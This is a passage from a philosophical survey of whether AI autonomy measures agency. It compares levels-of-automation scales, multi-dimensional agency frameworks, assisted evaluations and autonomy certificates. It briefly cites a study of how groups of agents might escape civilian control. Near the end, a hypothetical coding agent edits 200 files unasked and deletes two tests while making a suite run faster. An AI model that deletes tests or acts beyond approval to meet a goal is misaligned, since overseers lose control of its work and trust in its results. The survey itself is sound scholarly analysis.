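The example shows that how much a machine can do differs from how much it does alone. It is less clear that most people mean "how much a machine can do" by agency. The calculator agent has low agency only because it has few tools. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that artificial agents may not form true intentions, and they use "intention" for any impetus to act. In Davidson's sense, both agents might have no agency, and more tools wouldn't give them any. A person in an empty room would still be just as much an agent in that sense. The random robot is therefore better evidence that autonomy doesn't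 measure agency, though the calculator agent is good evidence that it doesn't measure power.

Even researchers who know the difference between agency and autonomy can find it hard to keep the words separate. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an AI agent, but uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only part of the definition that its experiments vary. The paper acknowledges this and states that the words are not synonyms. However, a reader who saw only a headline about "greater agency" would not know that the machines differed only in how independently they worked, and that their goals and abilities stayed the same.

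### Independence as part of agency

Some definitions make independence part of agency, which seems to undermine the third step of the argument. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) set out to distinguish agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time. The system pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. They add that an agent doesn't need anyone to supply its input or to interpret and use its output. Having its own agenda is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because the agenda can include goals that a designer has built in.

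A thermostat meets this definition, as Franklin and Graesser admit, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it senses next. A payroll program doesn't meet it, because its payslips don't normally affect its later input, and once it has run, it stops until somebody runs it again.

"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" includes the example of a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of the month, in its discussion of a looser definition from IBM. By the paper's own definition, this program would still not be an agent, because its payslips would not affect what it sensed later. Yet it could pay a whole company every month with nobody involved. So even under a definition that requires independence, a machine can be completely independent without being an agent.

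The reply works better against the claim that agents can have a low level of automation. On a strict reading, a purchasing program that has to wait for somebody's approval isn't an autonomous agent. But on that reading a human buyer who needs a signature isn't one either, and Franklin and Graesser's first examples of agents are human beings. It seems more reasonable to say that the program acts independently when it searches, compares and sends its proposal, although it cannot place the order. On this view, an agent doesn't have to do everything by itself, but it must do something by itself, which rules out a computer at level 1, at least for the task in question.

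Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also include autonomy among their criteria, but they mean something else by it. Their three criteria are:

- interactivity, which means responding to a stimulus by changing state
- autonomy, which means being able to change state without a stimulus
- adaptability, which means being able to change the rules by which one's state changes.

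None of the three criteria (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) depends on whether a machine needs permission to act. A garden timer counts as autonomous because it opens the valve without outside prompting, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A program that has to ask before every purchase could meet all three criteria if it kept revising its plans between requests and learned from the answers.

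For Floridi and Sanders, however, whether a machine meets the criteria for agency also depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer has chosen to consider and is unrelated to levels of automation. Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, illustrates the idea. It plays noughts and crosses with about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and a bead drawn at random from the box for the current position determines the move. After a win or a draw, the operator adds beads like the ones drawn during the game, and after a loss the operator removes the beads that led to it. These changes eventually stop Menace from losing.

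Someone who watches one game sees Menace choose moves but can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play change, so Menace meets all three criteria and counts as an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees only beads going in and out according to a fixed rule, and at that level of abstraction Menace is neither adaptable nor an agent.

The third step of the argument therefore needs a qualification, because on this account whether a machine is an agent depends on how someone chooses to describe it. But the descriptions differ in how much they include about the machine's workings, not in how much a person has to do. A person has to do all of Menace's physical work, which means finding the box, drawing the bead, marking the board and adjusting the beads afterwards. Menace would get the lowest possible grade for carrying out its choices, but it can still meet Floridi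 and Sanders's criteria.

The criteria may be too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles also meet them, as part of a case against calling existing AI systems agents in the way that people and other organisms are. If an octopus is one agent and not nine, responding, acting and adapting can't be enough to make something an agent. But someone who already counts a thermostat as an agent might be willing to count the tentacles too. Franklin and Graesser allow agents to contain other agents, and count each layer of one robot's control system as an agent.

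Floridi later dropped any suggestion that acting well requires understanding. According to Striano's *Can artificial agents act?*, he argued in 2023 that AI has separated successful action from intelligence. This makes it easier to call a machine an agent, but his claim is still about what the machine achieves and how, regardless of how much of the work people do.

### Computers that decide

The descriptions of levels 9 and 10 say that the computer "decides". Because agents make decisions, the scale might seem to classify machines as agents. Nyholm finds the same assumption in writing about automated cars and weapons. Philosophers describe these machines as making life-and-death decisions or choosing their own targets. Such descriptions imply that the machines are agents, but the philosophers often don't argue that they are.

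The word "decide" is ambiguous. If it means only selecting one of several options, then a lottery machine decides. If it means settling on an option for a reason, then a machine that decides probably is an agent. But the levels of automation differ in facts such as whether anybody can veto the computer's choice, and an engineer can't discover that a computer has reasons by checking such facts.

The computer on the undersea vehicle compares the handle, the frame and the bracket, and picks the handle. At level 4 it displays the handle as a recommendation, and at level 7 it closes the hand. The comparison could be the same at both levels. If picking the handle makes the computer an agent, it is already one at level 4. If not, it is hard to see how being allowed to close the hand could make it one.

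Even if a choice with no effect isn't a decision, and the computer therefore starts to decide only at a higher level, it doesn't follow that it becomes an agent at that level. We say that ministers decide and their advisers only recommend, but the advisers are agents too.

Tollon, discussing work by Johnson and Noorman from 2014, separates two meanings of autonomy that the word "decides" tends to blur. In engineering, an autonomous system can act without substantial human control. In moral philosophy, autonomy has traditionally been the basis for holding people responsible. The two fields also use "agent" differently, so an engineer may use both words correctly and still mislead a philosopher. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports from a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers that people in AI often describe agents without assuming that they have subjective experience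 or much moral responsibility.

Nyholm thinks that automated cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents but don't act on their own. He sorts agents by what they can do. The simplest kind pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, like an imaginary robot that roams a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, as a footballer does. If it does this under an authority who can stop it or take over, Nyholm calls its agency supervised and deferential. A responsible agent must also be able to understand criticism and either change its conduct or defend it.

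On this view, a car can be an agent even while a person supervises it. People start, watch and manage what the car does, and Nyholm regards this as a collaboration in which the humans have authority. One could doubt that a car can collaborate, and say that its passengers simply use it. Even so, the car could already be an agent, and higher levels of automation would make it more independent.

### Predicting a machine from its goals

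Dennett's view of belief and desire provides a better reply than the wording of the scale. If we can appropriately attribute goals to a machine whenever doing so predicts what it will do, then leaving it alone with a broad task may be what makes the attribution appropriate. Suppose a company asks a program to find out why sales fell last spring and leaves it to work overnight. Nobody could list its steps in advance, but if we assume it is trying to explain the fall, we can predict that it will look for sales records, and look elsewhere if they are missing. The more a person leaves to the program, the more useful such predictions become.

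This is a sound point about evidence, but most of the evidence comes from the breadth of the task and the flexibility of the program. We could leave the garden timer alone for a year and still predict it best from its settings. Dung borrows Dennett's observation that we can sometimes understand a chess program better by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen. This is just as true if the program only suggests moves to a human player, who decides what to play. So a machine at level 4 can have goals in Dennett's sense while a machine at level 10 has none.

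Dung accepts Dennett's test for a minimal kind of goal. A system passes if there are states it aims for in many different situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs them. Bacteria and chess programs pass, while tables and pocket calculators don't. A system that fails this test isn't an agent, however independent it is.

Dung also describes a more demanding way of having goals, in which a system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses this to work out which action is best. A system acting from habit just repeats actions that have turned out well. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by making a reward less valuable. If a rat no longer wants a food but keeps pressing the lever for it, the rat is probably acting from habit. Researchers could run a similar test on software, or inspect its algorithm, and the result would not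 depend on whether a person had to approve each of the software's actions.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects the appeal to prediction. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and software then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that this random variation isn't choice, that the apparent meaning of a model's words is derived rather than intrinsic to the model, and that the model doesn't own its statements as commitments. But Keshet is writing about the agency that moral responsibility requires, so one could accept all these claims and still call a language model an agent in Dung's minimal sense, which also includes bacteria.

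Keshet also argues that a mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully describes how these models operate. This is less convincing, since a complete description of a mechanism doesn't obviously exclude a true description of its goals. The argument therefore depends on the claims about commitment and meaning. Whether or not those claims succeed, they apply equally to a chatbot that drafts one letter and to the same model working unsupervised all night.

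### Four grades instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as only one part of agency. They grade a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it grades | Grade 1 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system acts without direction or oversight | Does a single task automatically, with direct oversight of the rest | Does every task without oversight |
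| Efficacy | How much it can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is | Has a small effect inside a simulation | Can reshape a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | How complicated its goals can be | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones |
| Generality | How many kinds of task it can do | Masters one task, such as a single game | Can do every human cognitive task |

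The autonomy grades are adapted from SAE's driving levels. At grade 3, the system does most tasks but relies on people for critical decisions. At grade 4, it does everything in certain circumstances, and people oversee it in others.

The efficacy grade combines the size of a system's effect (small, intermediate or comprehensive) with the type of environment it acts in (simulated, "mediated" or physical). In a mediated environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people. A small effect in a simulation scores 1, and each step up in effect or environment adds 1. A small effect in the physical world therefore gets the same grade, 3, as a comprehensive effect in a simulation. This scoring treats all the steps as equal, which isn't justified for an ordinal scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

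A system that scores zero because it has no goal is not an agent, and neither is one that scores zero because it can't affect its environment. The random robot could therefore get the top grade for autonomy and still not be an agent, so independence is not sufficient for agency in this framework either.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems in 2025. All four descriptions cover older technology, so the scores are useful for comparing profiles but not for judging what AI can do now.

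| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

As with machines that have a separate level for each function, we can rank only three of the six pairs. Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo, because the higher system scores at least as high as the lower one on every dimension.

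The remaining pairs can't be ranked, because each system rates higher than the other on at least one dimension. AlphaGo rates higher than ChatGPT on autonomy and lower on everything else. Waymo rates higher than ChatGPT on everything except generality. Waymo also rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy and equals it on goal complexity, but Claude is more general. A Waymo car drives itself across a city, while Claude works under supervision but can write, code and search the web, which the car can't do.

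Adding up the scores, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't do, would put Waymo ahead of Claude by 14 to 13. If generality counted double, they would tie at 16, and if it counted triple, Claude would lead by 19 to 18. The framework has no rule for how much generality should count.

Autonomy alone would be a poor substitute for the full profile. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, but Claude is two grades higher on each of the other dimensions.

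Some of the autonomy scores are also debatable. AlphaGo gets a 3 because people start and end its games, fix technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. It chooses its moves without help, so it would score higher if the task were only to play. Waymo's cars get a 4, although they too may ask people for help in unusual situations. As with levels of automation, the score depends on which jobs count as part of the task.

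Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a system's profile can change when developers give it different tools or use it in a different setting. Removing an approval step or connecting the system to a bank account can raise its autonomy and efficacy, while goal complexity and generality depend more on what the system is able to do. So if we accept their framework, raising a machine's level of automation does make it more of an agent in one or two of these four respects, but it doesn't give the machine goals it didn't already have.

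### Disagreements about the same machines

Dung also divides agency into dimensions, but uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. Lassiter and Bent use a different set of five: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and keeping memory and intentions consistent over time. All three frameworks separate acting alone from having goals, but they differ more on particular machines.

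Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a grade of 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. Dung thinks ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt, and that a language model without tools has no efficacy because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count the chatbot's influence on what people think and decide, whereas Dung requires an agent to affect the world without going through anyone else. Their disagreement isn't about how the chatbot works, so we couldn't settle it by experimenting on the chatbot.

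Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat human supervision as a limit on autonomy, while Dung treats it mainly as a limit on efficacy. In Dung's framework, a machine that only presents information for a person to act on lacks even minimal efficacy. A machine that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has low efficacy. High efficacy requires the machine to act successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring. A computer that moved from suggesting a grasp to making one would therefore gain some agency, even if its thinking had not changed.

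Dung accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, even though they have high values on every other dimension. Others may prefer to say that such people have as much agency as anyone but very few ways to use it. An approval step makes a machine that is an agent slightly less of one on Dung's view and only restrains it on the other, but the machine remains an agent on both.

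The most demanding of Dung's dimensions, acting for reasons, is close to what Davidson had in mind. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether there are simpler ways to act for reasons, and assumes that doing so doesn't require consciousness, but admits that this assumption is controversial.

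Language-model agents are obvious candidates for having at least beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls each character. The characters choose what to do by observing, reflecting and planning, which the paper compares to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. A follower of Bratman might see their stored plans as something like intentions, while Keshet would presumably deny that the plans were really theirs. The characters cook breakfast and go to work without asking anybody, but the case for their agency rests on how they form their plans, so it would be just as strong or weak if somebody had to approve each action.

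## What do the scales made for AI agents grade?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grades are one of several scales researchers have created for AI since 2023. Lassiter and Bent sort such scales by whether they describe how much of a task the system performs, the AI's role, or the user's role. Another scale, by Mitchell and colleagues, describes the program's code. The scales' shared vocabulary can be confusing. For example, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 of one scale, while the user is a "consultant" at level 3 of another.

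The scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is the easiest to match with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Its four levels allow a system to make recommendations only (levels 2 to 4 of the ten), act if a person approves (level 5), act unless a person stops it (level 6), or act on its own (level 7 and above). The other scales are harder to match because they grade more than the authority to act.

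### The AI's role

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, mainly grades ability. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do as wide a range of mental work as people can. The scale grades how well a system performs and whether it handles one kind of task ("narrow") or many ("general"). An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. A competent one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and an exceptional one reaches the 99th.

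Morris and colleagues also set out six levels of autonomy and estimated how capable an AI would need to be before people were likely to use it successfully at each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Ability that makes it likely | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Nothing | Sketching with a pencil | None | 1 |
| 1, tool | Minor parts of a task that a person controls | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | 4 |
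| 2, consultant | Substantial work, but only when asked | Generating code for a programmer | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | 4 |
| 3, collaborator | An equal share, with goals agreed together | Training a chess player | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI | No clear match |
| 4, expert | Leads the work, while a person guides it or does parts | Advancing scientific research | Expert AGI | 5 or higher |
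| 5, agent | Everything | A personal assistant that runs by itself | Exceptional AGI or better | 7 to 9 |

The last column is approximate because the ten levels apply to a single decision, while Morris and colleagues grade a whole working relationship. A grammar checker that proposes a comma and a model that proposes fifty lines of code are both at level 4 of the ten, since the person can ignore either suggestion. The ten levels don't record how much more work the model contributes.

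Morris and colleagues describe the highest level, "agent", as "fully autonomous", but it differs from level 10 of the ten because they assume that an AI at this level knows when to consult people. It resembles level 9, where the computer informs the person only if it decides to, except that the AI decides whether to ask.

Lassiter and Bent point out that reserving the name "agent" for this level departs from the historical use of the word, and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The name could also suggest that an AI becomes an agent once people stop guiding it, although the level describes only how much people leave to the AI.

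### Control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead grades how much of a program's control flow a model determines. Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run, including which ones it skips or repeats. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes this order in advance. The third column below follows a customer's refund request through the five levels.

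| Level | What the model determines | What happens to the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program shows the model's summary to a member of staff |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | The model labels the message as a refund request, and ordinary code does the rest |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model selects the refund function and fills in the amount |
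| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | The model looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and decides when the case is closed |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the computer then runs | The model writes a program to deal with the request |

These levels can't be mapped one to one onto the ten levels of automation. A router already chooses a path without asking anybody, so that choice is at level 7 or higher, and the same is true of the three levels below the router in the table. But a programmer could add a line of code to any of the four to make it wait for staff to confirm, and the choice would then be at level 5. A model could even write a whole program, display it and wait for permission to run it.

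Mitchell and colleagues say that at higher levels on their scale, the user gives less input and the developer writes less code. The confirmation line shows that the two don't always change together. Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of grading agents by inspecting their code. Inspection is cheap and safer than running the agent, but it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

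Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risks to people rise with the level. To support this, they collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys, case studies and news reports, listed the values at stake, and judged how giving up control would affect each one. They expected privacy, safety and security to suffer, while efficiency could improve or get worse. Their argument is strongest for the top level, where an agent writes its own code and may open a breach that its developers never foresaw. At the first four levels, developers choose what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties.

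Mitchell and colleagues reasoned about likely harms but did not measure how often harm occurred at each level. The levels also don't account for what the system controls. A router that sorts emergency calls could do far more damage than a multi-step agent that sorts holiday photographs.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is unclear about which systems developers should give up. Its table would count any program that writes and runs code as fully autonomous, but its text reserves the term for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". A model that writes a short script to average a column of figures, and runs it in a sealed test environment, meets the table's definition but not the text's. A ban based on the table's definition would cover a great many coding tools.

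Mitchell and colleagues call their levels "agentic" but doubt that AI has agency, because AI systems are not known to have the mental states that the standard theory of action requires. They therefore mean their top level to describe control.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after what the user does. They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request each time. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

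| Level and user's role | Who plans the research | What the user can do | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user | Start or approve each action | 2 to 5 |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | Varies by subtask |
| 3, consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Give feedback and ask for changes | 5 when it consults, 7 or higher otherwise |
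| 4, approver | The agent | Approve risky steps and help when the agent is stuck | 5 for those steps, 7 or higher otherwise |
| 5, observer | The agent | Read the activity log or switch everything off | 7 or 8 |

At level 1, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the two divide the work. For example, the agent might summarise reports while the user analyses the data. If a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides whether to get it. At level 3, the user can't edit the agent's draft directly but can tell it what to change. At level 5, the agent works around any obstacle it meets, and nobody can redirect it.

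Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart, since the agent does most of the work at both. Feng and colleagues separate them by the kind of question the agent asks. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm, offering alternatives only if the user says no.

None of the five Feng levels gives the user quite the same veto as Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, where the machine acts unless the person objects. The top level also differs from that of Morris and colleagues, whose autonomous AI consults people when it should. A Feng level 5 agent that stopped to ask its user a question would no longer be at level 5.

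The scale also defines "user" unusually, as whoever first requests the agent's services, human or AI. A chatbot that sends a medical question to a specialist agent is therefore that agent's user. If the chatbot approves every step the specialist takes, the specialist is at level 1, even though no person takes part in any of its decisions. In such a case the level doesn't measure human involvement, and someone would have to grade the chatbot and the specialist together to find out how much a person does.

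### Whether autonomy follows from capability

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from its capability. They contrast this with earlier frameworks, including Morris and colleagues', which tie higher autonomy to greater capability.

The two positions are closer than this suggests. Morris and colleagues write that ability "unlocks" levels of autonomy without determining which one people should use. Their example is a learner taking a driving test, who would need a car that didn't drive itself even if cars could drive themselves anywhere. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. With their five versions of the research agent, they make a good case that a developer can vary the user's role while the model stays the same. But the versions are only sketches, so they can't show that all five would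 produce a decent report.

Researchers still disagree about how much freedom a weak system can have. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to work only with an exceptional AGI. Feng and colleagues say that an agent of modest ability can act autonomously on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues seem to be right on this point, because a garden timer can run for a month without general intelligence. Developers also haven't waited for AGI before releasing autonomous agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that by the end of 2025 the public could use web-browsing agents that gave people no way to get involved once the agents had started.

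Ability was also difficult to establish, because *Levels of AGI* didn't include a test for it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from researchers at Google, calls the earlier levels a first step and proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticises many scales for mixing what a system can do with what an organisation should let it do. One solution is to use two scales, as the paper does in a scheme for ExxonMobil, the oil company where all six authors work.

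Reviewers first give a system a capability level, from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. This level sets the highest autonomy level they may consider, on a scale from A1 to A5. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and consider a lower autonomy level if it isn't. One of the company's systems can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which puts it at C4. The company allows it only A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly run repair could corrupt other data. The company could later raise or lower the system's autonomy level without reassessing what the system can do.

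The separation is useful, but the ceiling is too strict for simple systems. Zheng and colleagues place pattern-recognition models at C1, which limits them to A1, where a person starts every task. A spam filter is little more than a pattern recogniser, yet it moves thousands of messages without anyone starting it, and few people would object. The ceiling would make more sense if reviewers judged capability against the particular task.

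Users as well as developers influence how much autonomy an agent has. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Anthropic also concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. The level in use can therefore differ from both what the model could handle and what its developer intended.

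### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Most tests of agents have them work alone and count the tasks they complete. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, either a person or another AI, is available to help the agent and records the help it receives.

Suppose the testers choose 100 office tasks and set a threshold of 80. In the first round the agent works alone and completes 54, fewer than the 80 it needs for level 5. In the second round the user acts as an approver, accepting or rejecting proposed actions and supplying passwords, and the agent completes 68. In the third round the user also acts as a consultant, explaining preferences and commenting on plans, and the agent completes 83. The testers check the record of the user's help against the descriptions of the levels and place the agent at level 3.

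A level 1 result would take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at a guessed level. Testers who began at level 3 would see the agent pass, then see it fail with less help, and finish in two rounds.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. With the same scores, the agent would be at level 4 if the testers required 65 tasks and at level 5 if they required 50. If they required 90, it would need at least a collaborator. A reported level would therefore mean little without the threshold and the tasks.

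The level also depends on what the agent has at the start. If 12 of the 14 tasks gained in the second round needed only a password, an agent that had the passwords from the beginning would complete 66 tasks alone. With a threshold of 65, it would rise from level 4 to level 5 without getting any better at the work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to read records of finished jobs and rate how much steering the agent needed. It avoids this problem by not counting requests for essential information that only the user had.

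The choice of tasks also affects which level an agent can reach. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, excludes any task that an agent could complete in the same way without a person. That is sensible for studying cooperation, but an agent could hardly reach level 5 on the tasks that remain.

A more basic problem is that the evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much involvement its developer designed it for. The two match if the developer built the agent to ask for exactly the help it needs. Otherwise, the agent may need more or less help than its design calls for.

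Feng and colleagues list having to ask permission before every action as a feature of level 1, but their evaluation would put a very capable agent with this restriction at level 4. In the first round nobody answers, so the agent stops at its first request and completes nothing. In the second, a user who only clicks "approve" lets it finish every task. An agent with no way to receive help is at level 5 by design, but if it completes 54 tasks out of 100, it fails the test for level 5. The testers can't run a second round unless somebody gives it a way to accept approvals, which would change the design they were trying to grade.

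A better model could also raise an agent's grade while its approval settings stayed the same. This is a problem for Feng and colleagues, who proposed the evaluation because ordinary capability tests couldn't reveal a design decision. Their procedure is more informative than those tests because it shows what kind of help makes a difference, but it still largely measures capability.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, suggests a measure that is closer to the definition. It divides the number of points at which a person must approve by the number of consequential decisions in the work:

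*R* = *N*(required approvals) ÷ *N*(consequential decisions)

An agent that makes 20 such decisions and has to stop for approval at 5 of them scores 0.25, regardless of how well it performs. The measure weights every approval equally, so approving a small order of chemicals counts as much as approving a month of experiments.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues would like outside bodies to issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The issuer could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent along with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew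 the certificate if it later added a tool or moved the agent to a new setting.

Safety testers could use the certificate to decide what to focus on. They might concentrate on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and on whether the agent asks for feedback at the right time for one at level 2 or 3. The certificate could also help people who combine agents from several developers. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

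Feng and colleagues don't treat the level as a measure of danger. They compare an agent that can make money by itself with one that can do so after a single approval. A safety test that counted only unaided success would rate the second as safer, but if users readily give the approval, the risks are similar. This is a good reason not to treat Mitchell and colleagues' claim about risk as a rule for every case.

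However, the certificate sets the maximum level at which an agent may operate, while an assisted evaluation finds the minimum help it needs to reach the threshold. The agent in the office example needed a consultant, but that doesn't show that it would wait for one. When it failed at 46 tasks working alone, it might have stopped and asked for help each time, or it might have carried on and sent the wrong invoices. The evaluation gives the same level in both cases, but a certificate limiting the agent to level 3 is justified only if it stopped and asked. A certifier would have to test directly whether the agent stops when it should.

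*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses another scale, by Mirsky. As the paper describes them, agents at level 2 can carry out well-defined subtasks, and agents at level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond their competence and hand over to a person. The paper placed the agents it studied below level 3 because getting stuck and waiting is not enough to qualify. Learning to call for help could therefore move an agent up Mirsky's scale, whereas asking for more help moves an agent down Feng and colleagues' scale.

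### The levels in later risk and agency schemes

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help sort agents by risk. Levels 1 and 2 suggest low risk, levels 3 and 4 medium risk, and level 5 high risk. An assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other questions, such as how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its average.

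In the illustrative scores, a system that only advises people is at level 1 or 2 and averages 1.42, but it is high risk because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. An agent that makes purchases is at level 3 but only medium risk. The autonomy level makes little difference to these results. One of the twelve questions already covers how much people supervise the agent, and an agent that runs without supervision scores 3 on it, which is enough for the high-risk tier. The average makes no difference, because it can't reach 1.5, the cut-off for medium risk, unless at least one score is 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes an agent medium risk.

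Staufer and colleagues come closer to using a level to classify agents. To be included in their index of 30 products, a product had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Staufer and colleagues treat that level as equivalent to grade 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, where a system does most tasks alone and relies on people for critical decisions. That sounds at least as much like Feng and colleagues' level 3 or 4, so the cut-off isn't very precise. A product also had to pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings and handle a variety of tasks. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a person involved, not independent will.

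*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two separate scales. It treats Feng and colleagues' levels as a description of how people and agents interact, and adds five levels of "agency" for how much the agent can do. The second scale covers whether an action can be undone, because a deleted file is equally hard to recover whether or not a person approved the deletion.

Presgraves (2026) makes a more radical criticism in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, arguing that these scales miss self-direction altogether. In Presgraves's view, Morris and colleagues grade how people choose to deploy an AI, and Feng and colleagues grade a decision about the user interface. An agent could work for hours without help and then do nothing until somebody gave it another task. Presgraves therefore scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once while they are working for a user and once while they are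 idle. To score 4 or more when idle, a system must do something that no prompt, schedule or outside event triggered.

This scale grades the machine itself, which a level of automation does not. Claude Code averaged 2.29 when working and 0.57 when idle, while a companion program called Airi averaged 3.71 when working and 3.86 when idle. These results are weak evidence because Presgraves developed Airi, did all the scoring, and watched Airi for eleven months but judged the other five systems mostly from documents. The idle scores also depend on a debatable rule, under which a timer that wakes a program every hour counts as a schedule only if the timer, rather than the program's internal state, determines what the program does. Presgraves acknowledges the conflict of interest and that a rater who rejected the rule would lower one of Airi's scores.

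*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how groups of agents might escape civilian control, lists five dimensions of autonomy: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its surroundings are, how much authority it has, and whether it can create further agents. It attributes the risk to combinations of these, and says it uses a single level only where a deployment framework defines one. It still sorts the agents in its own scenarios into five grades, A0 to A4.

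## Can an agent with an open-ended task be given a level?

Suppose that in late 2026 an engineer gives a coding agent a single instruction, to make the company's test suite run twice as fast. The suite is a collection of small programs that check whether the company's software still works, and it takes 40 minutes to run. The agent times every test and finds that most of the delay comes from tests that each build a new database. It proposes either sharing one database or running the tests side by side, and the engineer picks the shared database. The agent then starts three helper agents to rewrite different groups of tests. It asks permission to install a software package, edits 200 files without asking, and deletes two tests it considers duplicates. Five hours later, it reports that the suite takes 18 minutes.

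The case is hypothetical, but some companies already leave agents working for hours. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code to review by morning. Most turns are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns was more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. Anthropic made long unattended sessions easier in August, so these figures may understate how long its agents work now.

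### One session on the ten levels

The table applies Sheridan and Verplank's levels to six decisions from the case.

| Decision | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
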